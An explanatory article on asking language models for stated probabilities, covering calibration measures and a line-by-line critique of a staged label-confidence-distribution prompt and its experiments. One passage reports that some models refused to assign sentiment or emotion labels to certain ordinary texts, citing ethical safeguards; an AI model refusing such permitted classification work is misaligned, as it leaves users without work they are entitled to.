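# Asking a language model for probabilities in steps, from label to confidence to full distribution

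## Stated probabilities and how they are scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A user can ask the model how likely its answer to a question is to be right, and it will write a number, such as 0.8 or 80%. This number is called a stated probability, though research papers mostly say "verbalized". It is ordinary output text, and nothing in the software makes it match how often the model is right, so its accuracy has to be checked.

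*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from emotion classification. The model read a short message from someone who feels sad and sorry for themselves but expects to snap out of it soon. Asked for a probability for each of six emotions, it returned 0.8 for sadness, 0.05 each for joy, love, anger and fear, and 0 for surprise.

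### Stated and token probabilities

There is another place to look for a model's uncertainty. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, yields the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. A stated probability exists only if someone asks the model for it.

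A token probability belongs to a string of words, while a stated probability is at least nominally about the claim the words express. A true claim that people can phrase in twenty ways may have a low token probability in each phrasing, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. A false claim can also have a high token probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

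Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they measured the token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rate of right answers. Comparisons between stated and token probabilities are therefore hard to interpret without knowing that context.

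### Why people ask for a number in words

Asking a model to state its probabilities is often the only option, because some commercial models return few or no token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which ones return them. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Google withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them in some configurations, but for at most 5 candidate tokens at each position, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Five candidates are too few for a distribution over 60 labels, the number in one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used.

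The companies' own pages are consistent with this. Anthropic's documentation for using Claude through OpenAI's software lists the request for token probabilities as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing support was a bug and was told that the feature was working as intended. OpenAI's case is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user quotes an error message that rules out token probabilities for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Other users there did get some token probabilities from GPT-5.x models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's guide lists no way to switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so if the rule in the error message still holds, that model's token probabilities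 are unavailable too.

The other reason is that later training can make token probabilities less well calibrated. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, its token probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. Companies then train it further on human judgements of its replies. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that this pushes probability towards whichever answer people prefer, whereas calibration requires spreading probability according to how often each answer would be right. In their comparison, feedback training generally worsened the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this can happen even while accuracy improves.

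Neither reason shows that the stated numbers are any good. For years the usual advice was to prefer token probabilities wherever a service exposed them. But Hsiao tested models as judges of other models' writing and now finds that stated confidence is a better signal than token probabilities on recent GPT models when the criterion is subjective. That result depends on a prompt that warns the model about overconfidence and has it argue both sides before deciding.

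### From training to prompting

Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They measured how often it was right on each type of question and trained it to give that success rate as its confidence. The training used about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction. The model remained moderately calibrated when they tested it on multiplication, division and questions with several right answers. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

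The following year, Tian and colleagues and, concurrently, Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without first training them to do so. Tian and colleagues found that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which they had to estimate by drawing ten answers per question because the services did not provide the real ones. Xiong and colleagues found the stated numbers mostly too high. Both groups wanted a confidence to go with an answer, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted the probability of every possible label and wrote a prompt that works up to it in stages.

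### Label, confidence, full distribution

A prompt can ask a language model for a label, a confidence, or a full probability distribution. The simplest is a label, the single class or answer the model picks, such as "sadness". A user can act on a label, and an evaluator can count how often such labels are right, but neither can tell from the label alone how certain the model was.

A confidence is one stated probability that the chosen label is correct, here 0.8. Its main use is deferral. The user sets a threshold, lets the software handle every case above it and sends the rest to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the share of cases handled automatically and, if the confidence is informative, the error rate among them. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports that nine models, tested on three datasets of two-way questions, used very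 few distinct numbers. The median was six usable threshold levels, with 58% of cases sharing the most common one, so an operator who wants to automate the 70% of cases with the highest confidence will probably find no threshold that does so. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking of cases worse in all six pairings tested.

A full distribution states a probability for each possible label, so it shows how the 0.2 left over from the confidence is divided among the other labels. A user can then set a threshold for one label, regardless of which label the model chose. For example, a helpline that wants to see any message with at least a 0.05 chance of fear would pick out the sad message, which it could not have known to do from the label or the confidence. If some mistakes are worse than others, the user can also use the full distribution to work out which action has the lowest expected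 loss.

With only two classes, the user can convert a label and its confidence into a full distribution. If the model answers "yes" with confidence $c$, the probability of "yes" is $c$; if it answers "no" with confidence $c$, the probability of "yes" is $1-c$. A "no" at 0.95 therefore means a 0.05 chance of "yes". Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence has a poor reputation partly because people skip this conversion. With six labels, the conversion isn't possible because the remaining probability could be divided in any way among the other five.

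### The measures

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it doesn't use the probabilities. Companies publish accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right: of all the answers given at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. No single answer can show this, so the usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, works on groups. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

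$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 of the 400 messages in a test set get a confidence of 0.8, no other messages fall in their bin, and 72 of their labels are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.08, and because the bin holds a quarter of the messages, it adds 0.02 to the total. The result depends somewhat on the binning. Kim and Kang use 10 bins, while Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, use 20. Tian and colleagues also describe a version with squared gaps, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. When the model gives a full distribution, ECE is usually computed from only the probability of the chosen label, so it doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining 0.2 among the other labels.

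The Brier score is a squared distance between probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. For a single confidence $c_i$, with $z_i = 1$ if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model writes $c$, the expected score is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest when $c = q$, so overstating and understating both make the score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, which ECE is not.

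For a full distribution over $K$ labels, the sum runs over every label, with $y_{ik} = 1$ for the true label and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

If sadness is the true emotion, the example scores $0.2^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$. If joy is the true emotion, it scores $0.8^2 + 0.95^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2 = 1.55$. The multi-class score runs from 0 to 2 and the single-confidence score from 0 to 1. On a two-class problem, the multi-class score is exactly twice the single-confidence score. Papers call both "the Brier score", so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

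Log loss, which Wang and colleagues report under the name negative log-likelihood, depends only on the probability that the model gave to the true label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(y_i)$$

| True emotion | Brier, confidence only | Brier, full distribution | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Joy | 0.64 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 0.64 | 1.65 | infinite |

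The measures diverge in the bottom row, where the true label is surprise. The multi-class Brier score is only slightly worse there than when the true label is joy, but the log loss is infinite, because the model gave surprise a probability of 0 and the logarithm of 0 has no finite value. One such case makes the average over a whole test set infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but the average then depends on the number they pick. A floor of one in a million turns the infinite entry into 13.8, and a floor of one in a trillion turns it into 27.6.

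Confident wrong answers dominate log loss even when all the losses are finite. Giving each of the six emotions a probability of one sixth every time would score $\ln 6$, about 1.79. On this emotion dataset, before any correction, Wang and colleagues report 2.11 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 2.64 for Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Both scores are worse than the uniform guess, although both models picked the right emotion more than half the time.

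AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is about ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win, and $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ for the confidences of the right and the wrong answer,

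$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that writes 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. If half its answers are wrong, its ECE is about 0.49.

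### The same number every time

The opposite failure, confidence that is calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is easier to miss. For example, a model that labels 1,000 messages, gets 800 right and gives every label a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.8. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence and no threshold can separate them. Yang and colleagues call such an estimator "perfectly calibrated, but barely informative". Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%.

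A hypothetical second model gets the same 800 answers right but varies its confidence. It states 0.95 on 800 messages and gets 760 of them right, and it states 0.2 on the other 200 and gets 40 right. Its ECE is also 0, but its AUROC is 0.875, and its single-confidence Brier score is 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the constant model. The difference of 0.09 is the second model's resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups of messages with different stated confidence. The constant model has a resolution of 0 because it gives every message the same confidence.

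Real models come close to this. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave nearly the same confidence throughout the tests by Sun and colleagues, while getting between 62% and 66% of its answers right. A milder version turns up in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares stated confidence with a signal taken from the model's internals and one based on consensus in its behaviour. The ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. (Those pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal.)

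A constant confidence can appear calibrated only while the questions stay about as hard as those used to choose it. In 2022, Lin and colleagues included a constant baseline, set to the value that scored best on their addition and subtraction questions. On multiplication and division, the constant had a lower calibration error than the trained model's stated probabilities, 8.5 against 19.0 percentage points, measured with a variant of ECE that uses equally filled bins. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 15.3 and 15.5 on the same scale. On the questions with several right answers, which were much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, the constant's calibration error rose to 31.1, against 16.4 for the stated probabilities.

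## The staged prompt, line by line

Wang and colleagues wrote their prompt for text classification, in which the model picks from labels the user has set in advance. The shortest version, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, has five instructions. The table pairs each instruction with a reply that would satisfy it if it were the only one. The numbers come from an example in the paper, a review recommending a film to everyone, for which the model returned 0.99 for positive and 0.01 for negative.

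| Line | Instruction | Reply that would satisfy it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Give a binary sentiment label (positive or negative) to the following sentence:" and then the review | positive |
| 2 | "Assign a confidence score (between 0 and 1.0) to this prediction." | 0.99 |
| 3 | "Give ONLY the probability distribution over the sentiment labels." | positive 0.99, negative 0.01 |
| 4 | "Give ONLY the probability, no other words or explanation." | 0.99 |
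| 5 | "Provide ONLY the probability in a format of Python dict." | {'positive': 0.99, 'negative': 0.01} |

The model receives all five instructions before it writes anything, and it sends back a single reply. If it follows the instructions, that reply contains only the dict in the bottom row, so the label and the confidence don't appear as separate items.

### What each instruction asks for

The first instruction is to choose one of two labels, so the model has to assign one of them even to a mixed or neutral review. The instruction uses the word "sentence" for the text, although film reviews often run to several paragraphs.

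The prompt next asks for a "confidence score" for "this prediction", which must mean the label from line 1, but it doesn't define the score. The two papers that Wang and colleagues drew on used more precise wording. Tian and colleagues asked for the probability that the guess is correct, and Xiong and colleagues explained in every prompt that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. Yang and colleagues later adapted Tian's wording to ask for a confidence score indicating the probability of being correct. Without a definition, a score between 0 and 1 on a sentiment task could also mean the strength of the sentiment. A lukewarm but clearly favourable review might then get 0.6, even though the probability that its label is correct would be 0.95.

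Line 1 tells the model to give a label, but line 3 tells it to give only a full distribution, with "ONLY" in capitals. The model can obey both only by deciding on the label and confidence without writing them down. Wang and colleagues evidently intended this, since they describe the restrictions as a way to get just the part of the output they wanted.

Line 3 also doesn't specify how many decimals to use or state that the probabilities should sum to 1, although "distribution" implies that they should. Nor does it require the distribution to agree with the label and confidence the model has just chosen. If a model chose "positive" at 0.9 and then wrote 0.7 for positive, it would break no instruction, and nobody could detect the change because the model never wrote the 0.9.

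The distribution already contains the other two answers. The label with the highest number is the model's choice, and that number is its confidence. Lines 1 and 2 therefore add no information to the reply. They are useful only if reading them leads the model to write better numbers or present them in a more usable form.

"Give ONLY the probability" in line 4 reads like a request for one number. Tian and colleagues used this exact sentence that way, in a two-turn procedure. The model first wrote its best guess. They then asked for the probability that the guess was correct, and added the sentence to stop the model from explaining itself. Wang and colleagues put the same sentence after a request for a distribution, where "the probability" has to mean the whole set of probabilities. A model that took it literally would write only one number, such as 0.99. The user couldn't tell whether that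 number belonged to positive or negative, and in a task with six labels would also be missing the other five numbers.

The last instruction, which asks for a dict, resolves most of this ambiguity. A dict (short for dictionary) is a Python structure that pairs names with values, so a lone number no longer fits. The user's software can also read a dict directly if no other text surrounds it. But the wording is still singular ("the probability"), and {'probability': 0.99} is a valid dict. The model has to infer from the earlier lines that the names should be the labels and that every label needs an entry. Tian and colleagues avoided this kind of ambiguity by including a template of the reply, with slots for the guess and the probability. Wang and colleagues' prompt has no template or worked example.

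### Two, six and sixty labels

For larger sets of labels, only lines 1 and 3 change. In the version for the emotion dataset, line 1 lists sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, and the distribution in line 3 is over "the 6 emotion labels". The largest version is for Amazon Massive, a collection of voice-assistant requests such as "lower all volume on speakers please". Its labels are 60 intents, or things a speaker might want done, and the count in line 3 changes to match.

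The labels are names without descriptions. That is harmless for sadness and joy, but the 60 intents include "general_quirky" and "iot_wemo_off", and the model has to know or guess that Wemo is a brand of smart plug. Four intents concern volume (up, down, mute and other). For the request about the speakers, the model gave 0.99 to down and 0.01 to mute. More recent prompts explain the options. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions that models make by choosing among fixed options, includes a description of every option.

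The final step also takes more work when there are more labels. With two labels, the model only has to subtract, but with 60, it has to divide the remaining probability among the other 59 and write out names like "recommendation_locations".

The layout also differs between models. Claude 2 and Mixtral received one block of text, with the review or message inside line 1 and the other four lines after it. For Claude 3, Wang and colleagues put all the instructions in the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions, and sent only the review or message as the user's turn. All the instructions therefore came before the text for Claude 3, but most came after it for the other two models. In the film review version for Claude 3, the labels are also reversed, "(negative or positive)", and line 3 includes the phrase "the 2 sentiment labels". These changes are small, but they could partly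 explain any difference in results between Claude 2 and Claude 3.

### The reason for the order

According to Wang and colleagues, the steps get progressively harder. The model first gives a label, then judges its confidence in that label, and finally states a probability for every label. They also say each step builds on the one before. This is intuitive, since someone who has already decided on sadness at 0.8 has only 0.2 left to divide among the other labels.

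Wang and colleagues credit the basic structure of their prompt to Tian and colleagues and the step-by-step guidance to Xiong and colleagues. The wording clearly draws on Tian's, but the resemblance to Xiong's prompts is looser. One of Xiong's prompts tells the model to analyse the question step by step before it answers. Another has it break the problem into steps, give a confidence for each, and then give its final answer and overall confidence. Xiong and colleagues multiply the step confidences together, so three steps at 0.9 give about 0.73. In both prompts, the model writes out the steps, and each step covers part of the problem. The three steps in Wang and colleagues' prompt are three descriptions of the same judgement, and the model writes only the last one.

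The earlier results don't establish that steps help, either. Xiong and colleagues found that their more elaborate prompts generally improved accuracy and calibration compared with just asking for an answer and a confidence. But no single prompt worked best across datasets and models, and the gains were smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in calibration when the model explained its reasoning first.

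### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on three public datasets: IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews in its test set; Emotion, with 2,000 short messages; and the English part of Amazon Massive, with about 2,970 requests. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, all through Amazon's Bedrock service. All the prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no solved examples.

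They ran each model at sampling temperatures of 0 and 1. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Sampling temperature is separate from temperature scaling, which they later used to correct the stated probabilities. The table gives the results at 0 before any correction. Each cell lists accuracy in per cent, then ECE in percentage points.

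| Dataset | Labels | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 93.5 / 3.7 | 94.2 / 5.2 | 93.2 / 3.4 |
| Emotion | 6 | 54.9 / 7.1 | 54.0 / 7.8 | 51.4 / 16.9 |
| Amazon Massive | 60 | 73.6 / 14.5 | 79.2 / 11.1 | 68.9 / 15.3 |

These results show that models from 2023 and early 2024 could fill in a distribution over as many as 60 labels and pick the right label far more often than chance, which on Massive would be under 2%. They don't show how well newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

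All three models were much more accurate with 60 intents than with six emotions, so more labels don't always mean lower accuracy. A request to turn down the speakers usually has one clear meaning, while a short message about someone's mood can fit several emotions. But both Claude models had their largest calibration errors on Massive, while Mixtral had its largest on Emotion.

The more accurate model did not always have the better calibrated probabilities. On IMDB, Claude 3 had the highest accuracy and also the highest ECE. Its stated probabilities there were too low, since the best-fitting correction made them more extreme. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that Claude outperforms Mixtral on both accuracy and calibration holds on Emotion and Massive, but on IMDB Mixtral had the lowest ECE of the three models before correction and still did better than Claude 2 after it.

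Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. With 2,000 messages and an accuracy near 54%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the 0.9-point gap between Claude 2 and Claude 3 on Emotion could easily be chance. Their 5.6-point gap on Massive is unlikely to be chance, though the different layouts may explain part of it.

Wang and colleagues also report that a sampling temperature of 0 generally gave better accuracy and calibration than 1. In their tables, accuracy was higher at 0 for all nine pairings of model and dataset except Mixtral on Emotion. Uncorrected ECE showed no clear advantage for either temperature, since it was lower at 0 in four pairings, lower at 1 in four, and equal in one.

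The results leave out replies that the software couldn't use. Some models refused to assign a sentiment or an emotion to certain texts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' ethical safeguards. Others added text around the dict despite lines 3 to 5. In these cases, Wang and colleagues sent the prompt again, several times if necessary, and sometimes changed "no other words" to "remove other words". They stopped when further attempts brought no improvement and dropped the replies that were still unusable.

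Few items were missing in the end. IMDB lost 1 to 12 reviews per model, and Emotion lost 0 to 16 messages. The largest loss was on Massive, where Mixtral finished with 2,932 usable replies and Claude 3 with 2,973. If Mixtral had matched Claude 3's count but got all 41 extra requests wrong, its accuracy would have dropped by only about one point. Wang and colleagues also recalculated the corrected results using only the items that all three models had answered. Accuracies changed by at most 0.5 points at a sampling temperature of 0 and at most 0.7 points at 1.

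### Whether the order helps

The paper justifies the staged order in a single sentence, claiming that it "empirically provides better performance in terms of both accuracy and more structured responses". The sentence doesn't identify the prompt that did worse or include a number for either benefit.

The experiments don't test the staging itself. Every result in the main text comes from a staged prompt. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues vary the number of decimals, the order of the labels in the list and the method of correction, but they never report a run with a step missing, with the steps in another order, or with a direct request for the distribution. Their closest test is of label order. They ran Claude 3 on Emotion with the original list, the reversed list and three random shuffles. Average accuracy was 54.2%, almost the same as the 54.0% from the original list alone, but average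 log loss was 2.58, noticeably worse than the original 2.30. So the position of a label in the list can affect the probabilities, but this doesn't show whether the model should consider a label before a distribution.

To support the claim about structure, Wang and colleagues would also need to report the share of replies that came back in the right form on the first attempt, and they don't. The nearly complete counts include replies from retries, some of which used different wording, so a poor prompt with enough retries could end up with similar counts.

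The sentence may well describe what Wang and colleagues saw while drafting the prompt. If so, it deserves about as much weight as any practitioner's tip, and it may not carry over to other models. Others could test their reasoning by checking whether the benefit grows with the number of labels, as it should, because the last step is trivial with two labels and laborious with 60.

There is also reason to doubt the mechanism, because a language model writes its reply from left to right, and these models had no hidden reasoning stage in which to write down a label first. In the paper's emotion example, the dict lists the labels in the same order as the prompt. If a model kept to that order for a message expressing surprise, it would write the numbers for five other emotions before the one for surprise, so it would have no written label or confidence to base those five numbers on. The instructions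 could still have an effect, because everything in the prompt influences what the model writes, but that effect would have to come from the description of the steps in the prompt, not from the model carrying them out in writing.

The closest later papers don't test the order either. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé), which is also Amazon work on text classification, cites the 2024 paper in passing. It compares asking for a label and its confidence with asking for the two best guesses, but never asks for a full distribution. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) has the model spread its probability over a set of candidate labels and an "other" category. The model can therefore hold back some probability when none of the candidates fits, which Wang and colleagues' prompt doesn't allow.

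Chen and colleagues show how researchers now get full distributions from commercial models. They ask seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to give a value for every option in a single reply, written in JSON, a data format much like a Python dict. Their software then divides each value by the total, so the model doesn't have to make the values sum to 1. They use one fixed prompt for each model family, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a different order of instructions would work better.

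Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), a different group, comment most directly on the 2024 work in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. They credit the earlier work as the first study of stated probability distributions, but note that it is unclear how its method performs compared with other ways of asking for stated probabilities. Their own prompt nearly reverses the staged order. The model reasons in writing, then lists the possible answers with probabilities that should sum to 1, and the answer with the highest probability becomes the label.

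Leaving out a separate label step lowered accuracy little or not at all. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 71.4% with the distribution prompt, 72.0% when it gave one answer and a confidence, and 71.4% when it gave only an answer. This is some evidence that a model doesn't need to commit to a label before it states a distribution. But GPT-4.1 could work towards an answer in its written reasoning before it assigned any probabilities, so this isn't a test of the staged prompt.

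## Steps as instructions, as written fields and as separate turns

Because a language model writes from left to right, one step can inform a later step through text only if the model has already written it down. While processing a sad message, the model may compute something that favours "sadness", and this can affect the numbers it writes later. But until the model writes the word, that label is only probable, not chosen. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), are an exception because they don't have to write from left to right.

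### What the model has in front of it

A user can split a request for a label, a confidence and a full distribution into steps in three ways. Below, $x$ is the text to classify, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the requests for these three outputs, in that order, and $\ell$, $c$ and $d$ are the model's answers.

With **steps as instructions**, the prompt names all three steps but the model writes only the full distribution. Wang and colleagues' prompt has this form, and the reply comes from

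$$p(d \mid x, r_1, r_2, r_3)$$

A direct request for the distribution would give $p(d \mid x, r_3)$, which differs only in leaving the two extra requests out of the prompt. No label or confidence appears to the right of the bar because the model never wrote one.

With **steps as written fields**, the model writes all three answers in one reply:

$$p(\ell, c, d \mid x, r_{1:3}) = p(\ell \mid x, r_{1:3})\; p(c \mid x, r_{1:3}, \ell)\; p(d \mid x, r_{1:3}, \ell, c)$$

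Here $r_{1:3}$ stands for all three requests. If the model has already written "sadness" and 0.8, it can take the remaining 0.2 into account when it writes each number in the distribution.

With **separate turns**, the user sends one request, waits for the answer and then sends the next:

$$p(\ell \mid x, r_1)\; p(c \mid x, r_1, \ell, r_2)\; p(d \mid x, r_1, \ell, r_2, c, r_3)$$

By the last turn, the model has the same material in its context as with written fields. But it chose its label before it saw any request for a confidence, and it reads each request just before answering it. Separate turns take three calls instead of one. A variant starts a new conversation for each step. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, the model first answers a question, then is given the question and its answer in a separate call and asked how likely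 the answer is to be correct.

Writing the label first can also do harm. Suppose a model, sampling at a temperature of 1, labels an ambiguous message "sadness" 55% of the time and "love" 45% of the time. Whenever it wrote "love", any distribution consistent with that label would have to give love the highest probability. A model that wrote the distribution directly could state 0.55 and 0.45 every time. Writing the label first would make each reply more self-consistent, but the probabilities would depend on which label the model happened to sample.

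### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a stretch of text, often hidden from the user, before its reply. If $h$ is that text, steps as instructions become

$$p(d \mid x, r_{1:3}) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid x, r_{1:3})\; p(d \mid x, r_{1:3}, h)$$

The hidden reasoning can contain "sadness, about 0.8". In that case the label and confidence are written down, even though the reply contains only the distribution. On models released after the paper by Wang and colleagues, the staged prompt could therefore work as they described. But the model doesn't have to go through the steps in its reasoning. It might also go through them after a direct request, and then staging would add nothing.

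Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether hidden reasoning can replace a written step. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had invented names like "tomil" and "varek", so the models had to rely on the definitions. Lin put the definitions in the schema, a machine-readable description of the fields the reply must contain, and compared replies that had only a label with replies that had a reasoning field before the label.

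| Model | Reasoning setting | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, reasoning field first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 100% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% |

Switching on hidden reasoning helped GPT-5.4 as much as adding the written field did. It didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly because the model reasoned very little about such short messages, while the written field added 17.5 points. So users can't assume that a model's hidden reasoning will include a step that would help if it were written out.

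The test covered a single task with only 48 messages, so each message is worth about 2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 98% and 100% without the extra field, so the strongest models no longer benefited from it on a task this easy. The field also held free reasoning, which gives the model much more to work with than the one-word label in the staged prompt.

### Asking for confidence in a second turn

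The oldest comparison of these forms covers only a label and a confidence. Tian and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, for an answer and its probability either in one reply or in two turns. They also ran versions with two and four guesses, each with a probability, and scored the guess to which the model gave the highest probability. The table gives the ECE.

| Guesses | Probability asked for | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
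|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| 1 | in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| 2 | in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| 2 | in a second turn | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| 4 | in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| 4 | in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

With one guess, the second turn made calibration worse on all three sets of questions. With two guesses, the difference was small and neither kind of prompt was consistently better. With four, the second turn again made calibration clearly worse on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues noted that the two kinds of prompt "sometimes differ drastically" in calibration, but did not establish why.

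Much of the gap came from the overall level of the probabilities. After temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities by one common factor, the second turn had the lower ECE in all six comparisons with two or four guesses (0.040 against 0.050 on SciQ with two guesses). With one guess, the second turn was still worse on TriviaQA and SciQ.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one model in June 2023, and Tian and colleagues published no two-turn results for the other four models they tested. The two prompts could also produce different answers, so a difference in confidence may partly reflect a difference in the answers.

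In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tried Tian's prompts on open models and found that none consistently outperformed the others. They chose two turns with a single guess for convenience, since they could then ask for confidence in answers they had already generated and stored. They didn't publish scores for each prompt, so a small or model-specific advantage could have gone unreported.

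### One prompt or a chain of prompts

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared written steps with separate calls on a task that also has three steps. The model answers a multiple-choice question, estimates its confidence, and decides whether to submit the answer or decline. In the hardest version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8 and declining scores 0. The expected score for submitting at confidence $c$ is $c - 8(1-c)$, which is positive only when $c$ is above 8/9, or about 0.89.

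One version of the prompt listed all three steps for the model to work through in a single reply. The other was a chain of three calls, with software passing each result to the next call. Wu and colleagues wrote three wordings of each version and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives averages over the six models, with the single prompt before the slash and the chain after it. The score is the average number of points per question.

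| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Replies that calculated an expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 81.7% / 81.9% | 0.214 / 0.273 | 4% / 42% | −0.60 / −0.16 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 83.5% / 84.1% | 0.201 / 0.197 | 11% / 54% | −0.39 / 0.01 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46.2% / 47.5% | 0.341 / 0.305 | 9% / 50% | −3.43 / −1.31 |

The chain made little difference to the label and the confidence. Accuracy was higher with the chain in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and dataset, and ECE was lower in 12. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 13–5 about 10% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 12–6 about 24% of the time. Calibration could also get much worse for individual models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ECE on MedQA rose from 0.202 to 0.482.

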